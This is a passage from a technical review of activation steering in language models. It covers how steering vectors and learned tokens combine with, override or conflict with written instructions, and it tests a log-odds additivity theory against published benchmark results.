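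The researchers also tested the concise and expert tones together, a pair whose vectors partly cancel. ORBIT raised the concise score from 5.75 to 6.38 and the expert score from 7.50 to 7.69. A simpler method, which rotates the activation separately for each tone and averages the two changes, reached 6.13 and 7.69. Before rounding, these averages are all multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from only 16 answers, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

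### Adding learned tokens to several written constraints

At the language processing conference ACL 2026, Radevski and colleagues presented learned inputs called steering tokens, mainly as a way to follow several constraints at once. Researchers can also test these tokens in combination with written constraints.

Placing two constraint tokens next to each other didn't work well, so the researchers trained a joining token to go between them, keeping the model and the constraint tokens fixed. They trained it to make the model's predictions after "constraint A, joining token, constraint B" match its predictions after both constraints written in words. They also added a penalty when the joining token pointed in a similar direction to any constraint token, so that it wouldn't become a copy of one.

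They trained the joining token on pairs from 11 constraints and held out four others: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. The table shows the share of answers that met every constraint when at least one was held out. Each combination had 1,000 test prompts, and the scores average over every possible order of the constraints:

| Model | Two: written (%) | Two: tokens (%) | Two: both (%) | Three: written (%) | Three: tokens (%) | Three: both (%) |
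|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.8 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 54.0 | 59.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 61.4 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 66.7 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.8 | 67.0 | 76.3 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 52.9 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 32.5 | 35.5 | 37.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 56.8 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
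| Gemma 3 4B | 39.9 | 37.4 | 49.5 | 21.1 | 18.8 | 26.7 |

Using the tokens with the written constraints scores higher than using the written constraints alone in every row. With three constraints, the gain ranges from 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B to 12.7 for Llama 3 8B.

The tokens may help more when there are more constraints. When Qwen3-8B had to follow one of the 11 constraints in the training set, adding the token to the written instruction lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 94.1%. When it had to follow three of them at once, adding the tokens raised its accuracy from 83.7% to 87.9%. A judge model rated the quality of successful answers equally high with and without the tokens.

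The combined prompt contains every constraint twice, once in words and once as a token. The experiments don't test a prompt with each constraint written twice in words, which might have produced part of the gain without any training.

The researchers trained a JSON token for Qwen3-14B and added it to combinations of three other constraints. Written constraints alone succeeded in 64.4% of cases, tokens alone in 53.5%, and both together in 67.5%. Order mattered most with tokens alone, where the best and worst orders of the same four constraints differed by 60 percentage points on average, compared with 19.5 for written constraints alone and 25.5 for both together.

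Radevski and colleagues also tried adding ordinary steering vectors for two constraints in Qwen3-8B, without the written constraints. At most 1.6% of the answers met both. The successful answers averaged only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, which suggests severe oversteering. This is weak evidence against combining vectors in general, since a lower strength or other layers might have worked much better.

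### Steering only the neglected constraint

If a model reliably follows two of three written constraints, the natural fix is to leave all three in the prompt and steer only for the one it misses. None of these experiments tests that. Radevski and colleagues come closest, but they supply a token for every constraint, including those the model already follows. *DIAL* evaluates its adapter on IFEval prompts with several constraints, but it doesn't steer for only the missed one either.

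Steering for one constraint should disturb the answer less than steering for three, but it could still interfere with the other constraints. Suppose the prompt asks for a concise, expert answer, and the model sounds expert but writes too much. Because the concise and expert vectors have a cosine of −0.45, adding the concise vector at strength 10 also lowers the component along the expert direction by 4.5. The answer could become short enough but lose the expert tone that the written instruction had produced.

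Steering tokens would make this easy to test. An experimenter could write all the constraints in the prompt, add the token for the one the model fails to follow, and count how often the token corrects that failure and how often it causes the model to violate each of the other constraints.

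## When the vector opposes the written instruction

In most of the experiments so far, the vector and the written instruction served the same goal, but they can also conflict. If a user asks for TensorFlow code while the vector pushes toward PyTorch, the output shows which has the stronger effect. The written instructions can also contradict each other, for example when the system message specifies bullet points and the user asks for a numbered list. A researcher can then try to build a vector that makes the model follow the system message, whatever its content. Such a vector has to represent a preference between two sources of instructions, which is harder to isolate than a preference for PyTorch or bullet points.

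### Asking for one library and steering toward another

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, tested vectors against explicit requests in code generation. They used five pairs of alternatives:

- PyTorch and TensorFlow, for machine learning
- Python and C++
- STL, the standard library of C++, and Boost, a collection of additional C++ libraries
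- Matplotlib and Seaborn, for drawing charts
- NumPy and CuPy, for calculations on arrays, with CuPy running them on graphics processors

For four of the pairs, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts for each alternative and 100 neutral ones. For Python and C++, the researchers took 162 problems from the MultiPL-E benchmark and made neutral versions by deleting the function signature, which reveals the language. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and other settings, and the other half for testing. They tested CodeGemma 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged which language or library each answer used.

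With neutral prompts and no steering, the models usually chose Python and NumPy and rarely chose C++, Boost or CuPy. Adding a vector shifted these choices in all three models.

The vectors often worked even when the prompt asked for the opposite. They pushed the models most effectively toward PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL and NumPy, and less strongly and consistently toward Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. The overrides were strongest in Qwen, where they also varied most between targets, and more moderate in Llama. Rahman and colleagues plot the shares but don't state them in the text. Most tests had only 50 prompts per condition, so a share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

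The way they built the vectors makes these overrides less surprising. Each one is a difference in means between prompts for the target (average μ₊) and prompts for its opposite (average μ₋). A prompt that asks for the opposite has, on average, the activation μ₋, so adding the vector at strength 1 gives

μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋) = μ₊

At that layer, the activations for a TensorFlow request now match, on average, those for a PyTorch request. The word "TensorFlow" is still in the prompt, but the later layers receive activations that no longer show the average difference between the two requests. If the activations for neutral prompts lie halfway between the two, steering them to PyTorch takes only half the strength. The calculation is approximate because the researchers average activations over the last few tokens of the prompt but add the vector at every token.

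Raising CodeGemma's steering strength from 1 to 4.5 on the Matplotlib and Seaborn pair increased the share of code that used the target library. Beyond a moderate strength, however, the code became repetitive or incomplete.

The judge identifies the library but does not check whether the code works. A program that imports PyTorch and then calls a TensorFlow function would crash, but the judge could still count it as a successful override. Running the code would show whether it works, and this would have been fairly easy for the Python and C++ pair because MultiPL-E includes tests for its problems.

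### Why common libraries might be easier targets

Rahman and colleagues suggest that models represent common libraries better, which is plausible, but there are two other possible reasons for the pattern.

A model may fail to follow requests for rare libraries even without steering. Suppose a model asked for CuPy writes NumPy code 40% of the time without steering. If a NumPy vector raises this to 80%, the vector has overridden the instruction in only 40% of cases. The conflict plots appear to show only steered outputs, so separating the vector's effect from the model's existing tendency would require prompt-only results.

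The alternatives also overlap. Seaborn builds on Matplotlib, so a typical Seaborn program imports both. Boost programs usually use the standard library too, and CuPy programs often include some NumPy. The judge must give such code one of two labels. The three targets reported as weak, Boost, Seaborn and CuPy, all come from these overlapping pairs. PyTorch and TensorFlow rarely appear in the same short program, and the vectors worked well in both directions for that pair. The evidence that a vector can override an explicit request is therefore strongest for PyTorch and TensorFlow, and the comparison between common and rare libraries is less certain.

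### Steering toward another language

A direct equivalent for natural language would be adding a German vector while the prompt says "answer in English". None of the language experiments reports this test, but several come close by steering against the language the prompt is written in.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used Qwen3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. To find a direction for Chinese, Srivastav recorded activations on 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, split their variation into 150 components, and kept the one that best separated the languages. These are the shares of Chinese characters in Qwen's answers with strong steering at layer 18:

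| Prompt language and steering target | No steering (%) | Language direction (%) | Random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, toward Chinese | 0.0 | 99.4 | 2.7 |
| Chinese, toward English | 89.0 | 0.1 | 86.6 |

The random directions were the same size as the language direction, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the switch. In Llama, though, random directions did cause some drift between languages in the late layers. Srivastav also varied the system prompt, including versions in English and in the target language, but gives no separate results for these.

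Steered answers could score well on language and still be poor. Srivastav describes the answers as fluent and faithful in meaning, but one example doesn't fit that description. The prompt was an English sentence about a diabetes researcher's caution over early results, and the model replied in Spanish that it hoped the information would be useful and asked what the question was about. Steering at Qwen's last layer produced text that was almost entirely Chinese but tended to be repetitive.

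Steering toward English was easier than steering away from it. When Srivastav removed the language component at Qwen's last layer instead of adding to it, the Chinese share of answers to Chinese prompts fell from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote in English. The code vectors also worked best when they steered toward the models' habitual choices.

In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), a steering direction for Chinese had no effect on Qwen3-4B's answers to English prompts until its strength reached about 30, when the language switched abruptly. At a strength of 50 in layers 18 and 19, the model wrote in fluent Chinese that Paris is the capital of France.

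In one test from *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering output language, a vector succeeded where a written request failed. The benchmark has the same 70 questions in 32 languages and scores answers on both language and relevance, from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.1 with "Respond in English" added to the questions and 95.9 with an English vector instead.

The score of 7.1 is suspiciously low. If every answer was relevant, it means that only 3.7% of the answers were in English, and 3.1% of the questions were already in English. The request for English therefore had almost no effect, although the same model scored 70.6 with "Respond in German". A fault in the English prompts may explain this better than a failure to switch languages. The vector's success is still informative, because the model answered in English even though most of the questions were in other languages.

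Results from the same benchmark suggest that a vector for a rare language would be unlikely to override a written request for English. Even with no opposing request, the Maltese vector scored 15.6 and the Tibetan vector 8.5, while written requests scored 68.7 for Maltese and 33.5 for Tibetan.

Steering can also override the subject of a question. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) steered Llama 3.1 toward either Isaac Newton or the American football player Cam Newton, and the model answered about that Newton even when the prompt clearly referred to the other. A user may not notice that a biographical detail belongs to someone else, though they can immediately notice an answer in the wrong language.

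### When the model returns to the question

Sometimes a steered model returns to following the written prompt partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave models 38 questions, such as how to calculate probabilities, and steered them with sparse-autoencoder features for unrelated topics. They adjusted the strength of each feature so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

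In one example, a vector steered Llama 3.3 70B toward a feature for body positions. The model began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The vector was still active during the second attempt, which included an irrelevant mention of Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

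Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%, while four smaller models improved in less than 1%. Without steering, the models gave 7,892 answers and never restarted. McKenzie and colleagues count only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude any answer that drifted back to the question without comment.

Adding a written reminder to stop and return to the topic raised the restart rate to 31.7% and the rate of successful recovery to 14.8%. First-attempt scores barely changed, so the reminder helped the model correct itself but did not prevent the vector from taking it off topic.

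Models seem to correct themselves mostly in reaction to the text already written. When given an off-topic opening, an unsteered model tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and almost always succeeded. The steered model tried in 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time, so steering makes this kind of correction less likely. These results concern unrelated topics, which are easy to recognize as mistakes. A model steered toward PyTorch may have no similar reason to restart, because PyTorch code still answers the question.

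### A vector meant to favor the system message

In many applications, the developer writes a system message and the user writes the rest of the prompt. The developer usually expects the system message to prevail if the two conflict. *Control Illusion* (2026) tested six models and found that they did not reliably follow the system message over the user's instructions, even when the two conflicted only over formatting.

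Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to correct this in Llama 3.1 8B with a vector. The idea came from another finding about the model. When a prompt attributed one constraint to a majority of professionals and the opposite constraint to a minority, the model usually followed the majority. Zeng hoped to transfer this obedience to system messages:

1. Take prompts where a majority and a minority make conflicting demands, and average the layer-12 activations at the last input token.
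2. Do the same for prompts where the system and the user make conflicting demands.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Add the result to the activations on new system–user conflicts.

The weakness of the subtraction is that the vector includes differences in the prompts' wording and in where the constraints appear, as well as in how often the model obeys the favored constraint. Comparing obeyed with ignored instructions, as Heo and colleagues did, is better suited to building a vector for obedience.

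Zeng then asked the model to explain linear regression. The system message required the word "like" at least 10 times, and the user wanted it fewer than two times. At strength 2, the answer was a good explanation with four uses of "like". At strength 8, it contained 20, in sentences such as "it's like a line". This met the system message's requirement, but the explanation had become repetitive and hard to follow.

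Zeng next swapped the two demands, so that the system message allowed fewer than two uses and the user wanted at least 10. A vector that favored the system message should have reduced the count. At strength 8, the answer instead contained 339 uses, mostly because it repeated "I's like a genius" over and over.

A conflict over word count gave a similar result. The question was what the capital of China is. The system message required fewer than five words, and the user wanted at least 30. Counting the words in Zeng's examples gives:

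| Strength | Words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | Good answer that obeys the user |
| 5 | 48 | Good answer that obeys the user |
| 7 | 29 | Correct answer that obeys neither |
| 8 | 9 | "I'm excited and happy to provide a detailed answer!" |
| 10 | 9 | An ungrammatical sentence that doesn't name Beijing |

Zeng describes the shorter answers as partial enforcement of the system message, but none of them meets its length limit. When Zeng swapped the demands, so that the system message asked for at least 30 words, steering still made answers shorter. Steering in random directions also shortened answers before the swap, so part of that effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

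Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. The longer abstract of *Who is In Charge?* adds that the vector may strengthen whichever instruction the model already prefers. The first "like" example doesn't fit this second explanation well. At strength 2 the model was closer to the user's limit, so strengthening its preference should have reduced the count, but the count rose to 20.

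Alternatively, the vector may mainly push the model toward a chatty first-person style rather than toward obeying anyone. At strength 8, all three answers begin with "I'm", although they are about linear regression and the capital of China. Both versions of the regression prompt also mention "like", which may make it an easy word to repeat once the text starts to break down. Repeating the test with a different keyword would show whether the vector promotes "like" itself. These are single examples, so they give no estimate of how often each outcome occurs.

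### Separating a preference from content

Swapping the two demands reveals the problem because it changes which instruction the system message contains but not what the vector contains. Suppose the alternatives are A and B. A vector's effect can include a preference for the system message, of size p, and a push toward A, of size s. If the two simply add up, the vector's effect on obedience to the system message is

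- p + s when the system message asks for A
- p − s when it asks for B

The average of the two effects is p, and half the difference between them is s. Suppose a vector raises obedience to the system message by 60 percentage points when the instruction is to use bullet points, and lowers it by 40 points when the instruction is to use numbers. Then p is 10 and s is 50, so the vector mostly pushes the model toward bullet points. An experimenter who tested only the bullet-point instruction would report a gain of 60 points in obedience.

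Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide. But a vector that represents a preference for the system message should help in both arrangements. The exclusion vectors that promoted the banned word are a related case.

### Steering conflicts in both arrangements

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, include this swap throughout their experiments. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, each with a program to check the answer, and tested eight models. Every model followed at least 94% of the constraints when there was no conflict. When the system and user messages conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged across models from 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 96%.

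They chose Llama for steering because it rarely followed the system message. First they trained probes on activations at the last input token to predict which side of the conflict the model would follow. The best probe was right 97% of the time on a test with equal numbers of both outcomes. A classifier given only the kind of conflict, the wording style and which side had which constraint reached 80%. So the activations contain information about the outcome beyond what the type of prompt provides. The probe results of Heo and colleagues did not establish this.

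To build the steering vector, the researchers trained a separate probe at layer 12 for each of four conflicts: JSON versus plain text, bulleted versus numbered lists, past versus present tense, and starting with "Hello" versus "Greetings". They averaged the four probe directions and scaled the result to length one. Averaging should reduce what is specific to each conflict and keep what the four have in common.

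The averaged direction worked much better than the separate directions it combined. At strength 5, its system-following rate was 39.5%, compared with 11% to 26% for the separate directions. At strength 7, it reached its best result of 53.0%, up from 13.2% without steering. The separate direction that best predicted the model's choice reached only 15.6%.

These rates exclude answers that a program identified as broken. This matters because one of the other directions appeared to reach 27.6% at a setting where 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops.

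The results at strength 7 differ greatly between the two arrangements of some conflicts:

| System message asks for | User asks for | Answers that followed the system |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | JSON | 85% |
| JSON | Plain text | Near zero |
| Present tense | Past tense | 95% |
| Past tense | Present tense | Near zero |
| Bulleted list | Numbered list | 97% |
| Numbered list | Bulleted list | Over 65% |
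| Start with "Greetings" | Start with "Hello" | 67% |
| Start with "Hello" | Start with "Greetings" | Over 65% |

For lists and opening words, the vector did well in both arrangements. A vector that only pushed toward bullet points could not also make the model write numbered lists when the system message asked for them. The model probably did not behave this way already, because an average of 13.2% without steering allows only about one of the eight rates to have been above 65%. These results are good evidence that the vector makes the model favor the system message to some degree.

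For JSON and tense, steering seems to push the model toward plain text and present tense. The researchers attribute both failures to a limit of the direction. One possible explanation is that the direction mixes a preference for which message to follow with the content of the instructions. If Llama followed the system message mainly when it asked for plain text, most of the probe's examples of system-following would also be examples of plain text, and the probe could not fully separate the two. The paper's opening illustration shows steering that makes the model obey a system message asking for JSON, but this almost never worked at strength 7.

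Steering also seems to have broken more answers where it succeeded. Weighting all eight arrangements equally would give an average of about 59%, even if the two failed ones scored zero and the two listed as "over 65%" scored only 65%. The reported average is lower, at 53.0%, because it pools all the unbroken answers, so the failed arrangements must have supplied more than a quarter of those answers.

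Balp-Straffon and colleagues give only one example of steering toward the user, and they report no success rate. The user asked for JSON, the system message specified plain English, and the model already wrote JSON without steering. Steering with a negative strength made the JSON more elaborate. Since the model followed the user in both cases, the example doesn't show that the vector can make it switch from following the system message to following the user.

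### Answers that pass the checker but lose their meaning

Some successful switches in this experiment did not produce useful answers. In one, the user asked for practical ways to save money on a tight budget, with the reply in the past tense, while the system message required the present tense. Without steering, Llama gave reasonable advice in the past tense. With steering at strength 5, it wrote "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money" and continued with more things the reader would be unable to do.

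The steered answer is in the future tense and follows neither message. The checker mainly detects past-tense verbs and labels an answer without them as present tense, so it counted this answer as following the system message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe this as a recurring failure, which means the 95% rate for present tense may be too high.

In another example, the system message required an answer about photosynthesis to begin with "Hello", but the user wanted "Greetings". Without steering, the model obeyed the user and wrote a detailed explanation of about 400 words. With steering, it began "Hello, I can't engage in conversation" and then gave a much shorter explanation, which said that plants make food from "carbon dioxide and liquids". The steered answer satisfies the system message, but a user would probably prefer the unsteered one.

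Swapping the demands would not reveal these failures, because the checker could make the same mistake in both arrangements. Detecting them requires a separate check of content, such as the yes/no questions Stolfo and colleagues used, or a person reading a sample of the answers.

### Swapped order and random directions together

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) shows how a test can rule out both a push toward particular content and a general disturbance. Its prompts contain two documents that support different answers to a question. The researchers looked for a direction in Qwen that determines whether the model uses the first document or the second. They steered 100 questions, each with the documents in both orders, for 200 prompts in total:

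| Steering | Answers based on the second document | Switches to the second | Switches to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | – | – |
| Positive | 74.7% | 41 | 1 |
| Negative | 32.2% | 1 | 35 |
| Random direction | 51.0–52.3% | – | – |

The steered percentages leave out answers that don't clearly use either document. Each document appears once in first place and once in second, so a vector that steered the model toward the content of certain documents would cause switches both from first to second and from second to first. Almost all the switches went the intended way, which shows that the vector acts on the document's position. A random direction of the same size had little effect on the answers, so the effect also requires this particular direction.

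The same tests on Gemma gave a weaker result. Steering switched the source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with two for a random direction. Of those 28 switches, 27 went the intended way. The Gemma vector therefore seems to represent the choice between documents, but it rarely changes the answer.

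## Do the effects of prompt and vector add up?

Suppose a written constraint raises compliance from 10% to 70%, and a vector alone raises it from 10% to 45%. Adding both gains to the 10% baseline would give 105%, which is impossible. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that avoids this problem by adding the effects on a different scale. This appears to be the only quantitative theory of the combination so far.

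### Adding in log-odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Chances below 50% have negative log-odds, so 12% has −2. Every number on this scale corresponds to a chance between 0% and 100%, so adding any number of effects still gives a valid chance.

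Bayes' rule provides the reason for adding on this scale. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence (the prior odds) by a factor for how well the evidence supports it, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Bigelow and colleagues treat examples in the prompt as evidence for a behavior, and steering as a change in its prior odds:

log-odds = b + γNᵏ + a·m

Here b is the starting value, N is the number of examples in the prompt, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of each unit of steering. The numbers γ and k describe how much the examples count. With k below 1, each further example adds less than the one before. (The paper writes 1 − α instead of k.)

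The steering term depends on the assumption that the log-odds of a behavior are a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, as in a linear probe. Under this assumption, adding a fixed vector changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

For example, take b = −4, γ = 1, k = 0.5 and a = 2. The chances of the behavior are then:

| Examples in the prompt | Steering against, m = −1 | No steering | Steering toward, m = 1 |
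|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Steering toward the behavior reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 4, and steering against it raises the number to 36. In general, the crossover comes at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/k)

### The experiment with personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on yes/no questions about five personas, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The prompt contained between 0 and 128 example questions with answers that fit the persona, followed by a new question. The researchers measured the probability of the fitting answer to the new question while steering the model with difference-in-means vectors at 29 strengths.

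They averaged the probabilities over 100 random sets of examples for each setting, which gave 725 averages per persona and model. They fitted the formula's four parameters to most of these averages and predicted the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The formula predicted the crossover points nearly as well, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97.

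The correlation was also high for Llama 3.1 70B (0.98) and for a task with three possible answers, where the examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96). It was lower (0.87) for traits the models already showed without examples, such as an interest in science.

The formula describes 725 averages remarkably well with four numbers, but the test is easier than it sounds. The researchers held out three neighboring strengths at a time, so most predictions only filled a small gap between strengths used to fit the formula. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so predictions that were all exactly ten points too high would still correlate perfectly with the results. A stricter test of additivity would also fit a second formula, in which the effect of steering depends on the number of examples, and compare the errors of the two.

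The formula also holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama 3.1 8B, it held up to about 3 for three of the personas and 1.5 for the other two. At much higher strengths, the answers approached chance, which is 50% on a yes/no question, even after many examples. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

### Predictions for written constraints

A written constraint is usually a single sentence, so there is no number of examples to put into the formula. The simplest adaptation, which Bigelow and colleagues do not make, is to replace γNᵏ with a fixed amount for the sentence. The log-odds in the four conditions should then satisfy

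combined = prompt-only + vector-only − neither

The subtraction is necessary because both single conditions already include the starting value.

On this account, the benefit of a vector depends on how often the words already work. These are the effects of a vector that adds 1 to the log-odds:

| Prompt-only | Combined | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 80% | 92% | 12 |
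| 95% | 98% | 3 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

For a small shift s, the gain is about s·p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. This agrees with the small gains Stolfo and colleagues saw for languages, where the written request nearly always worked. This match is weak support for the theory, because any method that fixes a constant share of failures would also gain little where failures are rare.

The prediction is more distinctive when the vector opposes the instruction. Suppose the written instruction sets the log-odds of obeying at 6, and each unit of opposing steering subtracts 2. At strengths from 0 to 5, the chance of obeying is then 99.8%, 98%, 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. The first unit has little visible effect, but the third and fourth together reverse the outcome. The sudden switch to Chinese at a strength of about 30 in *Perturbation Probing* fits this pattern, and so do vectors that override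 an explicit request for a code library. But if each prompt switches at a different strength, the average over many prompts will change gradually.

### Testing the sum on IFEval

The *DIAL* results for IFEval cover all four conditions, so they allow a direct check that neither paper makes. For Gemma 2 9B with the adapter at α = 1, the steps are:

1. Convert the three starting figures to log-odds. Neither (9.6%) gives −2.24, prompt-only (72.8%) gives 0.98, and vector-only (44.4%) gives −0.22.
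2. Subtract "neither" from vector-only. The adapter's own effect is −0.22 + 2.24 = 2.02.
3. Add this to prompt-only: 0.98 + 2.02 = 3.00.
4. Convert back to a percentage: 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 95%.

The measured figure is 76.9%. For Ministral 8B, the three log-odds are −2.38 (8.5%), 0.14 (53.4%) and −0.87 (29.6%). If the effects added up, the combined log-odds would be 0.14 − 0.87 + 2.38 = 1.65, or 84%, but the measured figure is 65.1%.

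The same calculation for all six models, at two settings of the adapter, gives:

| Model | α = 0.5: predicted (%) | Measured (%) | α = 1: predicted (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.5 | 77.1 | 95.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1 | 71.9 | 96.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.7 | 78.0 | 94.8 | 75.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 69.7 | 63.2 | 87.9 | 66.7 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 96.6 | 85.2 | 98.1 | 85.6 |
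| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 58.0 | 83.8 | 65.1 |

At α = 1, the prediction is between 12 and 24 points too high for every model. The adapter raises Gemma's log-odds by 2.02 on its own but by only 0.22 when the constraint is also in the prompt. Across the six models, the adapter keeps between none and a third of its effect when the prompt includes the constraint.

The prediction is more accurate at α = 0.5, and for Ministral it is within two points. Part of this improvement is unavoidable, since a smaller predicted gain leaves less room for error. But Gemma and Llama also keep a larger share of the adapter's effect at α = 0.5 (about 30% and 35%) than at α = 1 (11% and 6%).

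Pass rates for whole prompts therefore do not add in log-odds, at least with this adapter. Several explanations are possible, and some are consistent with the original theory.

### Overlap between the words and the vector

Under Bayes' rule, pieces of evidence add up only if each contributes something new. For example, two newspapers that reprint the same report count as one source. The adapter learned to imitate the written instruction, so much of what it contributes may already be in the prompt.

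The theory also assumes a fixed push, but the adapter pushes less when the written instructions have already moved an activation toward its threshold. The scaling formula of Stolfo and colleagues has a similar effect, so combining either method with written instructions should produce smaller gains.

Overlap can't explain all the results, because some vectors raise accuracy more in combination than the sum predicts. Used alone, Heyman and Vandeputte's fixed-strength vectors changed accuracy by no more than about two points in three of four models. If accuracy with neither vector nor written constraint was near 10%, as in the other experiments, a two-point rise corresponds to a gain of only 2 to 5 points on top of their written constraints, but the measured gains were 6 to 16 points. The written constraints may have supplied details that these vectors lacked, as probably happened with the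 ending-phrase vector.

Heyman and Vandeputte also explain that, for a prompt to act exactly like a constant steering vector, its effect on the activations would have to lie along a single direction and be equally strong at every token. The strength in fact varies from token to token, so adding a constant vector is not the same as strengthening the prompt. The vector may miss some of the prompt's effects and add others that the prompt does not have.

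### Averages over easy and hard prompts

Even if log-odds add perfectly for every single prompt, they need not add for the averages. Suppose 75 of 100 prompts respond well to both methods and 25 hardly respond to either:

| | Neither | Words only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 responsive prompts | 12% | 96% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 25 unresponsive prompts | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| **Average** | **9.3%** | **72.5%** | **45.5%** | **75.7%** |

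The last column comes from adding log-odds within each group. A prediction from the first three averages alone would be 96%, which is twenty points too high. These invented averages are close to Gemma's real ones, so this explanation alone could account for a gap of the observed size.

The real prompts do not divide into such distinct groups. In the invented example, the combination would fix about 14% of the prompts that fail with words alone, but Gemma's adapter fixed 31%. Some of those real prompts must have been easier to fix than the example's unresponsive group.

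A narrower set of constraints should reduce the problem. *DIAL* reports that on the whole-response constraints, Gemma scores 17.3% at baseline, 81.1% with only the prompt and 63.3% with only the vector. The sum predicts 97.3% and the measured figure is 86.5%, so the gap is 11 points instead of 18. This is only a hint, because these figures count individual constraints instead of whole prompts, and the group still mixes letter case with languages and word limits.

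Classifier-free guidance provides a cleaner check because, at α = 2, it doubles the instruction's effect on the log-odds between any two tokens by construction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a related result for steering in a simplified model, where adding a vector multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor before rescaling. If pass rates behaved like single-token probabilities, doubling the instruction's effect would bring Gemma's pass rate to 98.5% and Ministral's to 93.4%. Their actual pass rates with guidance are 76.2% and 67.1%.

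So the pass rates fall far short even when the token-level effects add exactly. The IFEval figures therefore show that a developer can't use the formula to forecast a benchmark score, but they don't refute additivity for a single choice between two words, which is much closer to what Bigelow and colleagues tested.

### Obeyed constraints that the vector breaks

If a vector raised the log-odds of compliance on every prompt, real breakages would be rare. The adapter broke 24 prompts that Gemma passed with words alone and 21 that Ministral passed with words alone. Without breakages, Gemma would have reached 81.3% and Ministral 68.9%, still about 14 and 15 points below the predictions. Across the six models, breakages account for a fifth to just under half of the gap, and the rest comes from failures that the adapter should have fixed but didn't.

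*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) may help explain both problems. The study measured how steering changes a model's preference between pairs of opposite answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the log-odds of one answer over the other rose in a nearly straight line at low strengths, as the additive theory requires, then flattened. The models' ability to produce a valid answer of either kind was highest near zero strength and fell as steering strengthened in either direction.

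They explain this by supposing that strong steering moves activations outside the region the later layers can handle. Their formula for the preference is

log-odds = (β + a·m)·D + b

where β is what the original activation contributes, and D falls from 1 toward 0 as the activation leaves its usual region. D multiplies β as well as the steering term, so a strong vector can weaken the effect of the words.

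Suppose β is −2 without the written constraint and 3 with it, the vector contributes 2, and b is 0:

| | Neither | Words only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, D = 1 | 12% | 95% | 50% | 99% |
| Half lost under steering, D = 0.5 | 12% | 95% | 50% | 92% |

The vector looks equally good on its own in both rows, but in the second row, adding it to the prompt gives a worse result than the prompt alone. Xu and colleagues varied the steering but not the prompt, so they did not test this consequence of their formula. The formula fits their curves closely, with R² (the share of variation explained) mostly above 0.95, but the close fit is less impressive because the formula has up to nine adjustable parameters.

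*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) supports the general idea with a task in which models predict numbers from a bell curve. Steering in a straight line tended to distort the predictions, while steering along the curved path of the model's own activations kept them closer to the target. A vector can also affect properties it was not meant to. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering toward sadness affected the model's judgment of anger.

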